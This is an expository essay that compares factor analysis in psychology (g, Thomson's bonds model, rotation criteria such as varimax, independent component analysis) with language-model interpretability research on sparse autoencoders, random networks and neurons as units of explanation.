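Although *T* enters every ability, as a realist would expect of *g*, Van der Maas and colleagues answer that it is only a sum of unrelated limits. One person may have a high total because of an exceptional memory and another because of a gift for language, so there is no single biological quantity to look for. The two accounts also differ on whether a change specific to one ability spreads to the others. In the simulation above, raising one limit by a unit would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by .19. In the factor model, improving the part of a score that is unique to one test does not change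 scores on the other tests. Thurstone's question about whether training one ability improves another is therefore directly relevant to choosing between the accounts.

So far mutualism is mostly a demonstration that such a mechanism could work. Van der Maas and colleagues cite examples of abilities that help each other, but did not fit the model to real test scores. Some versions might be testable on correlations alone. For example, if the abilities are arranged in a circle and each helps only its neighbours, the resulting correlations match no factor model. The simple version, in which every ability helps every other equally, is statistically equivalent to a single factor with equal loadings, so correlations cannot distinguish the two.

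### What the correlations leave open

Thomson's bonds model and Spearman's model are also "statistically indistinguishable", according to Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary's *Measuring Mental Capacity* (2013), even though they offer radically different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, suggests looking beyond correlations to tell such models apart. With three factors and ten tests, people's expected scores must lie in a three-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional space of possible scores, whereas thousands of bonds impose no such limit. This difference would be hard to use in practice. A psychologist would have to separate expected scores from noise, perhaps by testing the same people many times, and any lasting skill specific to one test would also move people off the slice.

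Johnson shows that the cause remains underdetermined even if one accepts a single common factor and knows its loadings exactly. With four tests, the model needs five uncorrelated quantities, the common factor and a unique part for each test, and four scores per person cannot fix their values. For the loadings in the table above, the best estimate of the factor from the scores captures about 74 per cent of its variance. The other 26 per cent can be any variable that is unrelated to the scores. With the same loadings and correlations, a bell-shaped remainder may mean that the ability is spread evenly around the average, while a skewed one would imply a small group of exceptionally able people.

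Testing more people does not help, because the problem persists even when we know the correlations exactly. Adding tests can help, but Johnson argues that it may also change what the factor represents. Suppose the original four tests ask people to rotate objects mentally, and a fifth asks them to find their way between a church and a school. The new factor may represent mental rotation or some broader spatial ability, and there may be no fact about which it represents.

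One response is to discard the part of the factor that the test scores don't determine. The philosopher John Norton has argued that when two theories make the same predictions and differ only in surplus structure, that structure probably represents nothing real. Johnson objects that the surplus is essential in factor analysis. No weighted sum of the test scores can be a common factor in the model's sense, so an analyst who keeps only the best estimate gives up the claim that a common cause explains the correlations. This objection seems fair. The summary view provides a definite number for each person and predicts the test scores as well as the factor allows, but it doesn't explain why the tests correlate.

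### Factors as classifications

Cyril Burt described factors roughly as convenient summaries. According to a contemporary reviewer, *The Factors of the Mind* (Burt, 1940) argued that factors "result from the principles of classification and method of analysis" that an investigator employs. In Burt's view, psychologists use factors as other scientists use rectangular coordinates, to simplify the description of their facts and help organise them. He thought a factor could still have psychological significance, depending on whether the traits and people were properly chosen. Map coordinates are also only partly conventional, since the earth's rotation fixes the equator but an international conference chose the Greenwich meridian.

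In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused believers in *g* of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. The charge has some force because, whenever all the measures correlate positively, principal component analysis returns a first component on which they all load positively, whatever produced the correlations. The existence of such a component is therefore not evidence for a real thing behind it.

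Johnson thinks that Gould misjudged factor analysis by calling it "brutally empirical". Gould mostly discussed principal components, whereas the common factor model accepts a somewhat worse fit to the data in order to posit a cause. Knowingly positing a cause is making a hypothesis, which need not be a mistake. Tredoux adds that if reification is an offence, Thomson committed it a thousand times over by positing bonds. That is a good reply to anyone who believes the bonds are real, but it does not affect the more modest use of Thomson's model as a counterexample. *g, a Statistical Myth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Shalizi as denying that thousands of independent abilities are "a serious depiction of how thought works". The counterexample only requires that the usual signs of *g* appear in the model without *g*. A reasonable complaint in the same discussion is that the argument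 would be more persuasive if the rival model were at least somewhat credible as an account of thinking.

Burt's description fits sparse autoencoders in at least one way, since the features they return change with the dictionary size the researcher chooses. But Thomson raised the possibility that the standard evidence would appear even without the supposed cause, and testing that requires an experiment.

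### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on trained and random transformers in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and its weights are random numbers before training. If SAEs find interpretable features because training put them there, SAEs should do badly on an untrained network.

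The researchers compared trained Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, to three kinds of random network. The first was the model at the start of training. For the second, they replaced every weight with random noise that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The third was similar but kept the trained token embeddings. They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but used a fresh random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so the embeddings did not identify the tokens. At several layers of each version, they trained TopK SAEs with 64 directions for every dimension and 32 active at once.

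Heap and colleagues scored 100 directions from each SAE. For each direction, they gave a language model examples of text on which the direction was active and had it write an explanation. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked and had it use the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. A score of .5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect judgement.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often much worse for the control. In the smallest model, the random networks got somewhat lower explanation scores. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. The explanation score was also not very sensitive to the SAE. A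 deliberately crude SAE, with two directions per dimension and four active at once, reconstructed the activations much worse but got similar explanation scores.

Two examples help explain the result, since both are directions that detect particular tokens. In one random network, a direction in layer 20 was active on the token "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. The language model's explanation was that it represented nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In a different random network, a direction in layer 28 responded to "lat" in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov.

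Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is low when one token accounts for nearly all of the activity. This measure did distinguish trained from random networks. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, while in random networks it was generally lower and did not show this increase. Some directions in the trained model were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well, whereas in random networks a wider spread tended to go with a worse explanation.

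Heap and colleagues give two possible reasons why random networks do so well. First, text may already have a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. If an activation vector is *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse code, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but keeps the same code. Second, random networks may make their inputs sparser. To test this, they passed artificial sparse data and bell-shaped noise through a small random network. SAEs could represent the original sparse data with much sparser codes than the original noise, but there was little difference between the network's outputs for the two. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. The control suggests that even if a network can supply sparsity by itself, the interpretable content depends on the network being able to tell tokens apart.

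Here, as in Thomson's experiment, researchers applied a standard criterion to a system they knew lacked the supposed cause, and the system passed. High explanation scores are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the features, just as a good hierarchy was weak evidence for *g*. Heap and colleagues are as careful as Thomson not to overstate the result, and do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

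The resemblance has limits. Thomson's dice contained no general factor, but the random networks did contain information about tokens, which the SAEs correctly detected. It would be a mistake, though, to credit that information to training. Random bonds and a single factor can produce the same correlations, whereas a simple measure of token spread distinguished the random networks from the trained ones. Nobody proposes random weights as an account of how a trained network works, so a closer counterpart to Thomson's bonds would be a second dictionary, with quite different directions, that reconstructed the same trained network's activations equally well.

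## The case that a network's own neurons are the right units

During 2026, several groups argued that researchers do not need a dictionary, and so do not have to choose between rival ones, because a network's neurons already provide its axes. Psychology has no full counterpart to this view. In the comparison with factor analysis, neurons correspond to tests rather than factors, and psychologists do not treat tests, which people write, as the units of the mind. The idea is less strange for networks because neurons are working parts of them. As recently as 2023, however, Bricken and colleagues had concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to SAEs.

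### Where the axes come from

A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both read from a running sum called the residual stream and add their results to it. If r is the residual stream for one token, the simplest kind of MLP computes

h = σ(Ar)

m = Bh

and adds m to the stream. A and B are matrices, and the entries of h are the activations of the layer's neurons. The function σ acts on each entry separately. A common choice sets negative entries to zero and leaves the others alone.

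This step ties the computation to the neuron axes. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), which σ turns into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (√2, 0). σ leaves these unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Only reordering the neurons, or rescaling them by positive amounts, leaves the result intact. In a factor model, by contrast, the factor scores go straight into a weighted sum, so an analyst can rotate them and undo the rotation in the loadings.

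Many recent models multiply two numbers individually for each neuron, with one number acting as a gate. A gated neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and researchers often describe the two signs, or poles, separately.

The residual stream behaves more like the factor model. Every block reads from the stream r through a matrix A and writes to it by adding the output of a matrix B. If we rotate the stream by a matrix R and replace each block's A by ARᵀ and B by RB, the network computes exactly what it did before, since ARᵀRr = Ar. We should therefore not expect the stream's individual coordinates to have any special meaning.

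The coordinates of the residual stream turn out to be special in trained models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. They ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam could be responsible with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. If Adam is the cause, the stream's special coordinates are a by-product of training, whereas the neuron axes are part of the function the network computes.

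Axes with this special status are called a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for axes with which the architecture encourages features to align. Features may still not align with them. For example, two features could lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, and separating the features would require a rotation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can look mixed even though the network has no more features than neurons.

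The neuron view is also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If that is right, neurons might replace SAEs for MLPs, but the residual stream would still have to be decomposed some other way.

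### Neurons that grow offshoots

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the broadest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay labelled as a working hypothesis. It proposes that most neurons that look like jumbles result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then adds others, each related to something it already detected. One neuron started with the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated patterns. Cammarata argues that if superposition were the cause, the things that share a neuron would have nothing in common, and we would learn almost nothing from its contents.

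In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The figures from 2023 were far lower. When Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their one-layer model rated from 0 to 14, the median score was 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a direct measure of progress.

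Cammarata's experiment on InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, makes a better comparison. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer and blamed superposition. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the original neurons had mixed features because there were too few neurons, the mixing should have persisted in a network of the same size. This is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models, which have to deal with many more kinds of input.

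### What neurons contribute

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP is divided into many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, the error in its predictions, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from the rare occasions when it is strongly active.

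Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do on those occasions by tracing which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell passages on which the neuron was active from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is lenient, because "American states" would probably separate the Colorado neuron's passages from random text almost as well as "Colorado" does. Heap and colleagues had also already shown that explanations can score well even on networks with random weights. In a harder test, the language model had to predict the neuron's activity token by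 token. Removing a neuron damages the network's predictions, and when Tigges and colleagues put the predicted activity in its place, they undid 73 per cent of the reversible damage. A vague description would do badly on this test, but the test covers only the range in which the neuron is strongly active.

A neuron can activate on a mixture of inputs and still do one thing through its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, and reports that these vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neuron can therefore add more or less of its vector, or subtract it, but cannot add a different one. *Part 1* gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for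 John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of when that neuron activates does not mention "John".

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They read the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens. According to Elie's *J-space, open models*, the J-lens nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer changes, averages this over many prompts, and translates the result into words. The 1 per cent figure is therefore most informative about contributions that words can express. Shone and Dunlap also examined the recall of facts, and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

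Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, for example to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They fixed every neuron outside a selected set, or circuit, at its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, a circuit of around 100 was enough to control the choice, and one of about 200 preserved the preference almost perfectly.

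Arora and colleagues also compared two ways of describing the same MLP. Circuits built from its neuron activations (h) were about a hundred times smaller than equally faithful circuits built from its outputs (m). Since m is h multiplied by a matrix, it contains no information that h lacks. They suggest that the neurons do better because their axes are privileged. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't separate the effect of the axes from that of size, because h has 14,336 entries and m only 4,096.

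The comparison with SAEs was closer. SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons under an older method of scoring each unit's importance, but a newer method closed the gap. Neurons have a practical advantage because they need no second network and leave no reconstruction error.

But even a small circuit may be too large to interpret. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues' method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out by hand 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. The researchers list the lack of a principled way to cluster neurons as a limitation. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) proposes such a method, a matrix factorisation that describes activations with combinations of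 neurons. The paper reports that the days of the week share a core set of neurons and that additional neurons, exclusive to each day, distinguish them. If groups like these are the real units, researchers again have to decide which combinations to use, which is a good part of the factor analyst's problem.

### How many neurons, and on which text

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000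 to 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

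These numbers don't necessarily conflict with circuits of a hundred neurons, because the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues preserved a single choice between two verb forms and held the other neurons at their averages, while inneratom-ai preserved the model's predictions in general and set the other neurons to zero. A rising count is also compatible with Cammarata's claim, since a larger model could use more neurons that each serve one function. But it makes the claim less useful for reading a whole prediction neuron by neuron.

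The study also found reasons to think that the original figure made neurons look better than it should have. Tigges and colleagues had left one part of the model untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. When this expert is included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent, though ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 per cent. Expert neurons also look unusually selective, partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

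Another objection is that bad explanations of neurons can look good on a narrow range of inputs. Shone and Dunlap list the way explanations change with the dataset among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents lie behind Goodfire's results, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post reports no experiment, so it gives a reason to test the descriptions further rather than evidence that they fail. A different dataset can change an SAE's directions, much as a different battery of tests can change the factors, but it can change only the descriptions of a trained network's neurons, since their axes are fixed.

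Some researchers doubt that labelling neurons does much to explain a network. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone. Both comments came before the measurements by Tigges and colleagues, but those measurements mostly concern individual neurons and do not yet explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

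### Counting jobs

The best-known mixed neuron, in InceptionV1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years it was a standard example of a neuron that detects two unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, *Media Monitor* reports. The neuron's responses did not change, but this better description explains them with one feature instead of two.

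That may well be a discovery, and one could test it by showing the network V shapes without cats or cars. Still, the example shows how much the 90 per cent figure depends on judgement. Cammarata acknowledges in a long footnote that the figure varies with how far one looks into weak activations, where a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to other voyages and to steam engines, and with what one regards as "one thing". Tigges and colleagues concede that the word "polysemantic" also depends on judgement, which is partly why they study a neuron's role in circuits instead. A researcher can also mistake one concept for several. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, which could look like a jumble to someone who knows little thermodynamics.

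Deciding that a neuron has one main job is much like naming a factor. In Armstrong's example, Tom Swift gave the name "compactness" to a component that mixed several properties of metal boxes, and someone determined to find a common thread can usually do so. Recursive generalization makes this easier, because a chain of small, reasonable steps can connect almost any two ideas. Interpreters of neurons have less freedom than Swift, because they have to work with the neurons the network has, while he could choose the number of components and the rotation as well as the names.

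Researchers could test how much the remaining freedom matters by mixing real neurons with fakes, each made by splicing together the activations of two randomly chosen neurons. People or language models would then count each neuron's jobs without knowing which neurons are real. If the raters also found one main job in the fakes, the 90 per cent figure would reflect the raters more than the network. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure.

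## Whether the data can fix the axes

Unlike researchers who work with a network's own neurons, factor analysts and users of SAEs have to choose their axes, and they hope to use the data to do so. Correlations alone can never show which set of axes to choose. But if the factors are skewed or sparse, other properties of the data can contain information about their axes, and several theorems give conditions under which this information is enough to recover the axes.

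### Three models of four tests

Suppose a very large group of people takes two verbal tests, vocabulary and reading, and two spatial tests, puzzles and mazes. The tests in each pair correlate at .64, and tests from different pairs correlate at .32. A single factor can't explain these correlations, because it would make the tetrad products equal, and they differ (.64 × .64 = .41, but .32 × .32 = .10). Each of the three models below reproduces all six correlations exactly, apart from rounding in the loadings.

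| | Oblique: verbal | Oblique: spatial | Orthogonal: first | Orthogonal: second | General | Verbal group | Spatial group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .80 | 0 | .77 | .21 | .57 | .57 | 0 |
| Reading | .80 | 0 | .77 | .21 | .57 | .57 | 0 |
| Puzzles | 0 | .80 | .21 | .77 | .57 | 0 | .57 |
| Mazes | 0 | .80 | .21 | .77 | .57 | 0 | .57 |

In the oblique model, the two factors correlate at .5, so vocabulary and reading correlate at .8 × .8 = .64, and vocabulary and puzzles at .8 × .5 × .8 = .32. The orthogonal model has two uncorrelated factors, and each test also loads weakly on the other pair's main factor. To three decimal places, the loadings give .773² + .207² = .64 within a pair and 2 × .773 × .207 = .32 across pairs. The last model has three uncorrelated factors. The general factor contributes .57² = .32 to every correlation, and each group factor adds another .32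 within its own pair.

The models give different predictions for what would happen if teaching could raise one factor without changing the others. Raising the verbal factor of the oblique model by one unit would improve vocabulary by .80 and leave puzzles unchanged. Raising the first factor of the orthogonal model by one unit would improve vocabulary by .77 and puzzles by .21, and raising the general factor by one unit would improve both by .57.

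### Why the correlations cannot choose

The factor model implies the correlation matrix ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ. Take any invertible matrix T with one row and one column for each factor. Replace the loadings Λ with ΛT, and the factor correlations Φ with T⁻¹ΦT⁻ᵀ, where T⁻ᵀ is the inverse of T with rows and columns exchanged. The part of the matrix that the common factors explain becomes

(ΛT)(T⁻¹ΦT⁻ᵀ)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTT⁻¹ΦT⁻ᵀTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΦΛᵀ.

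Every T meets its inverse and cancels, so the new model fits exactly as well as the old one. A person's factor scores change from ξ to T⁻¹ξ, which leaves the predicted test scores Λξ as they were. In the example, the matrix

T = [ .966 .259 ; .259 .966 ]

turns the oblique model into the orthogonal one. Vocabulary's loadings of .8 and 0 become .8 × .966 = .77 and .8 × .259 = .21, and the correlation between the factors falls from .5 to 0. One can also picture each factor as an arrow and let the cosine of the angle between two arrows be their correlation. The oblique factors are then 60 degrees apart, and T moves each of them outwards by 15 degrees, until they form a right angle.

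The orthogonal model has two factors, while the model with a general factor has three. We can add a third factor to the orthogonal model with a loading of zero on every test, which does not change the correlations it predicts. Rotating the three axes together then gives the model with a general factor. As Thurstone noted, correlations do not determine the number of factors either.

Even when the number of factors is settled and every factor must have variance 1, an analyst with *m* correlated factors can still choose *m*(*m* − 1) numbers freely. That is two numbers for two factors and ninety for ten.

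The correlations can fix the plane in which the factor axes lie, once the unique share of each test's variance is determined from them. That share is 36 per cent in all three models. *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* states that the classic condition for determining it, from Anderson and Rubin in 1956, requires at least five tests when there are two factors. The four-test example therefore takes the 36 per cent as known. More verbal and spatial tests would make this assumption unnecessary, but the axes could still be rotated within the plane.

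### How rotation criteria choose

Thurstone's answer was simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints the five rules he published in 1947. Every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and every factor should have several tests that do not load on it. For any two factors, several tests should load on one and not the other, few should load on both, and, if there are four or more factors in total, many should load on neither.

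Thurstone judged the result by eye. He plotted each test as a point, with its loadings on two factors as coordinates, and turned the axes by hand. In a convincing plot, most points lay near the origin or in two streaks along the axes. If the points were spread evenly inside a circle, he wrote, the figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". He thought his rules were probably enough to make the solution unique, but he had no proof.

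Later psychologists replaced the eye with formulas. The most popular, Henry Kaiser's varimax, looks among uncorrelated factors for the rotation that maximises

V = Σₖ [ mean(λⱼₖ⁴) − (mean(λⱼₖ²))² ].

Here λⱼₖ is the loading of test *j* on factor *k*, and each mean runs over the tests. The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor, which is high when some tests load strongly on the factor and others hardly at all. In the example, *V* is .15 for the orthogonal model. Rotating its axes by 45 degrees gives one factor with loadings of .69 on every test and another with loadings of .40 on the verbal tests and −.40 on the spatial ones. The squared loadings on each factor are then equal, so *V* is 0. Varimax assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and works against any factor on which all tests load equally.

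*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models' benchmark scores, places varimax in a family of criteria that differ in how heavily they weight the second term. Quartimax, which drops that term, rewards solutions in which each test depends on few factors, whereas varimax rewards factors that each involve few tests. Promax raises the varimax loadings to the third or fourth power to make a target, then lets the factors correlate so that the loadings can come closer to it. In the example, cubing turns .77 and .21 into .46 and .01, so the small loadings nearly vanish from the target.

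Other criteria allow correlated factors from the start. Direct oblimin minimises

Σₖ<ₗ [ mean(λⱼₖ²λⱼₗ²) − γ mean(λⱼₖ²) mean(λⱼₗ²) ],

where the sum runs over pairs of factors. Quartimin is the case γ = 0. It penalises only tests that load on both factors of a pair, so its value is zero for the oblique model, the lowest possible. The researcher chooses γ, and this choice affects how strongly the factors correlate. *Temporal Functional Factor Analysis of Brain Connectivity* (2025) explains that increasingly negative values make the factors less correlated, and advises against positive values because they can produce degenerate solutions.

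All these criteria are smooth functions of the loadings. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* that such functions are almost flat near zero, so they barely distinguish a loading of 0 from one of .02. If some tests really do depend on several factors, smooth criteria typically return many small loadings where the true ones are exactly zero. Liu and colleagues instead minimise the sum of |λⱼₖ|ᵖ over all loadings, with an exponent *p* between 0 and 1. At *p* = 1, this applies to the loadings the same penalty that older SAEs place on their codes.

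Liu and colleagues prove that if each test depends on at most one factor, and no factor is redundant, any such exponent recovers the true loadings up to the order and signs of the factors. When some tests depend on several factors, smaller exponents are more likely to succeed. In an example with seven tests, three of which load on both factors, *p* = 0.5 gives the true loadings and *p* = 1 gives a different solution with fewer zeros. But smaller exponents make the minimum harder to find, so they recommend starting with *p* = 1 and using a smaller exponent as a check. Their method assumes that the true loadings are sparse and that the researcher knows the number of factors.

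For the four tests, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Vocabulary's loadings | Correlation between the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Varimax | .77 and .21 | 0, by requirement |
| Oblimin with γ = −1 | .77 and .07 | .35 |
| Quartimin | .80 and 0 | .50 |
| Sum of absolute loadings | .80 and 0 | .50 |

The correlation a psychologist reports between verbal and spatial ability, whether .35 or .50, therefore depends partly on the people tested and partly on the criterion used to choose the axes.

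A preference for zeros doesn't guarantee a meaningful factor either. Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2026), in *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models*, observe that a factor may involve only a few questions and still be hard to interpret if those questions are unrelated. They use the freedom to rotate to give similar loadings to questions with similar meanings. In simulations, this recovered the true loadings better than the standard uncorrelated rotations did, provided that similarity of meaning was a good guide to the loadings. On real questionnaires, similarity of loadings agreed closely with similarity of meaning, which Tuazon and colleagues take as evidence that the wording of questions and psychological traits are linked. But the method searches for the rotation with the closest agreement, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

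Confirmatory factor analysis, with its zeros chosen in advance, can sometimes remove the freedom to rotate. Sturma gives an example with five statistics about local areas and two uncorrelated factors. If population, employment and services share only the first factor, then population's loading on it must be

√(r₁₃r₁₄ / r₃₄),

where *r*₁₃ and *r*₁₄ are population's covariances with employment and services, and *r*₃₄ is the covariance between those two. Here the data do determine the loading, up to its sign. However, not every pattern of zeros is so helpful. Sturma counted 562 patterns, with up to seven variables and three uncorrelated factors, that pass a preliminary condition on the position of the zeros. Only 174 of them determine the loadings up to sign. And a researcher who picks a helpful pattern can still pick the wrong one, since the four tests fit the zeros of the oblique model and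 those of the general-factor model equally well.

### When factors leave a trace of their axes

Everything so far used only correlations. If the factors are bell-shaped, nothing else in the data can help. For two independent factors of this kind, the probability of the scores ξ₁ and ξ₂ is proportional to

exp(−ξ₁²/2) × exp(−ξ₂²/2) = exp(−(ξ₁² + ξ₂²)/2).

The joint density of independent Gaussian factors with equal variance depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of scores is round and has no preferred axes. Correlated Gaussian factors form a stretched cloud, which a suitable linear transformation T makes round again. With Gaussian factors and noise, the three models of the four tests therefore imply the same distribution of test scores, and testing more people would not distinguish them.

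But the bell shape is the exception. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that independent variables form a round cloud only if they are bell-shaped. Suppose two independent factors each have a variance of 1, with a score of 0 for 90 per cent of people, 3.16 for 5 per cent and −3.16 for the other 5 per cent. Most of the people who are not at the centre then lie on one of two lines, which are the factor axes. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the new scores are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. For example, someone who scored 3.16 on one factor and 0 on the other now scores 2.24 on both.

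Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised variable, measures this difference. It is 3 for a bell-shaped variable and 10 for each of the original factors, but only 6.5 for each of the rotated ones. A mixture of independent factors generally has a distribution closer to the bell shape than the factors themselves, so an analyst can look for the original axes by searching for the directions whose distributions are furthest from it.

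This is the idea behind independent component analysis (ICA). *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined it as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible, whereas principal component analysis only removes correlations. As *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* recounts, Comon proved that one can recover the mixing matrix, the counterpart of the loadings, except for the order and scale of its columns. The proof uses a theorem of Darmois and Skitovitch. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that enters both sums must be Gaussian. Wrong axes can therefore give independent components only if they mix Gaussian factors, so the data fix all the axes as long as no more than one factor is Gaussian.

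Rohe and Zeng used the same reasoning to defend the psychologists' practice. They proved that varimax, applied to the principal components of a large data set, estimates the true factors if these are independent of one another and all have a kurtosis above 3. Textbooks had long taught that rotation makes factors easier to interpret but cannot estimate anything. Rohe and Zeng also proved that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3. On this view, when Thurstone looked for streaks and zeros, he was unknowingly checking whether the data could fix the axes. In a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contain, Rohe and Zeng found such streaks running at an angle to the principal components, and varimax lined them up with the axes.

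The defence works better for newspaper articles than for mental tests. Test publishers often rescale scores to follow a bell curve, and many abilities may be roughly bell-shaped anyway. Thurstone's streaks were in plots of loadings, where each point is a test. They count as evidence only if we regard the tests as random draws from a population of tests in which loadings on different factors are independent. But psychologists choose their tests deliberately. If someone had replaced the four tests with ones that all need both verbal and spatial ability, the streaks would have disappeared, even though the people and their abilities were the same.

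Even in favourable cases, the data can contain only weak evidence about the axes. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) finds that varimax can fail when kurtosis approaches 3 or the number of factors grows.

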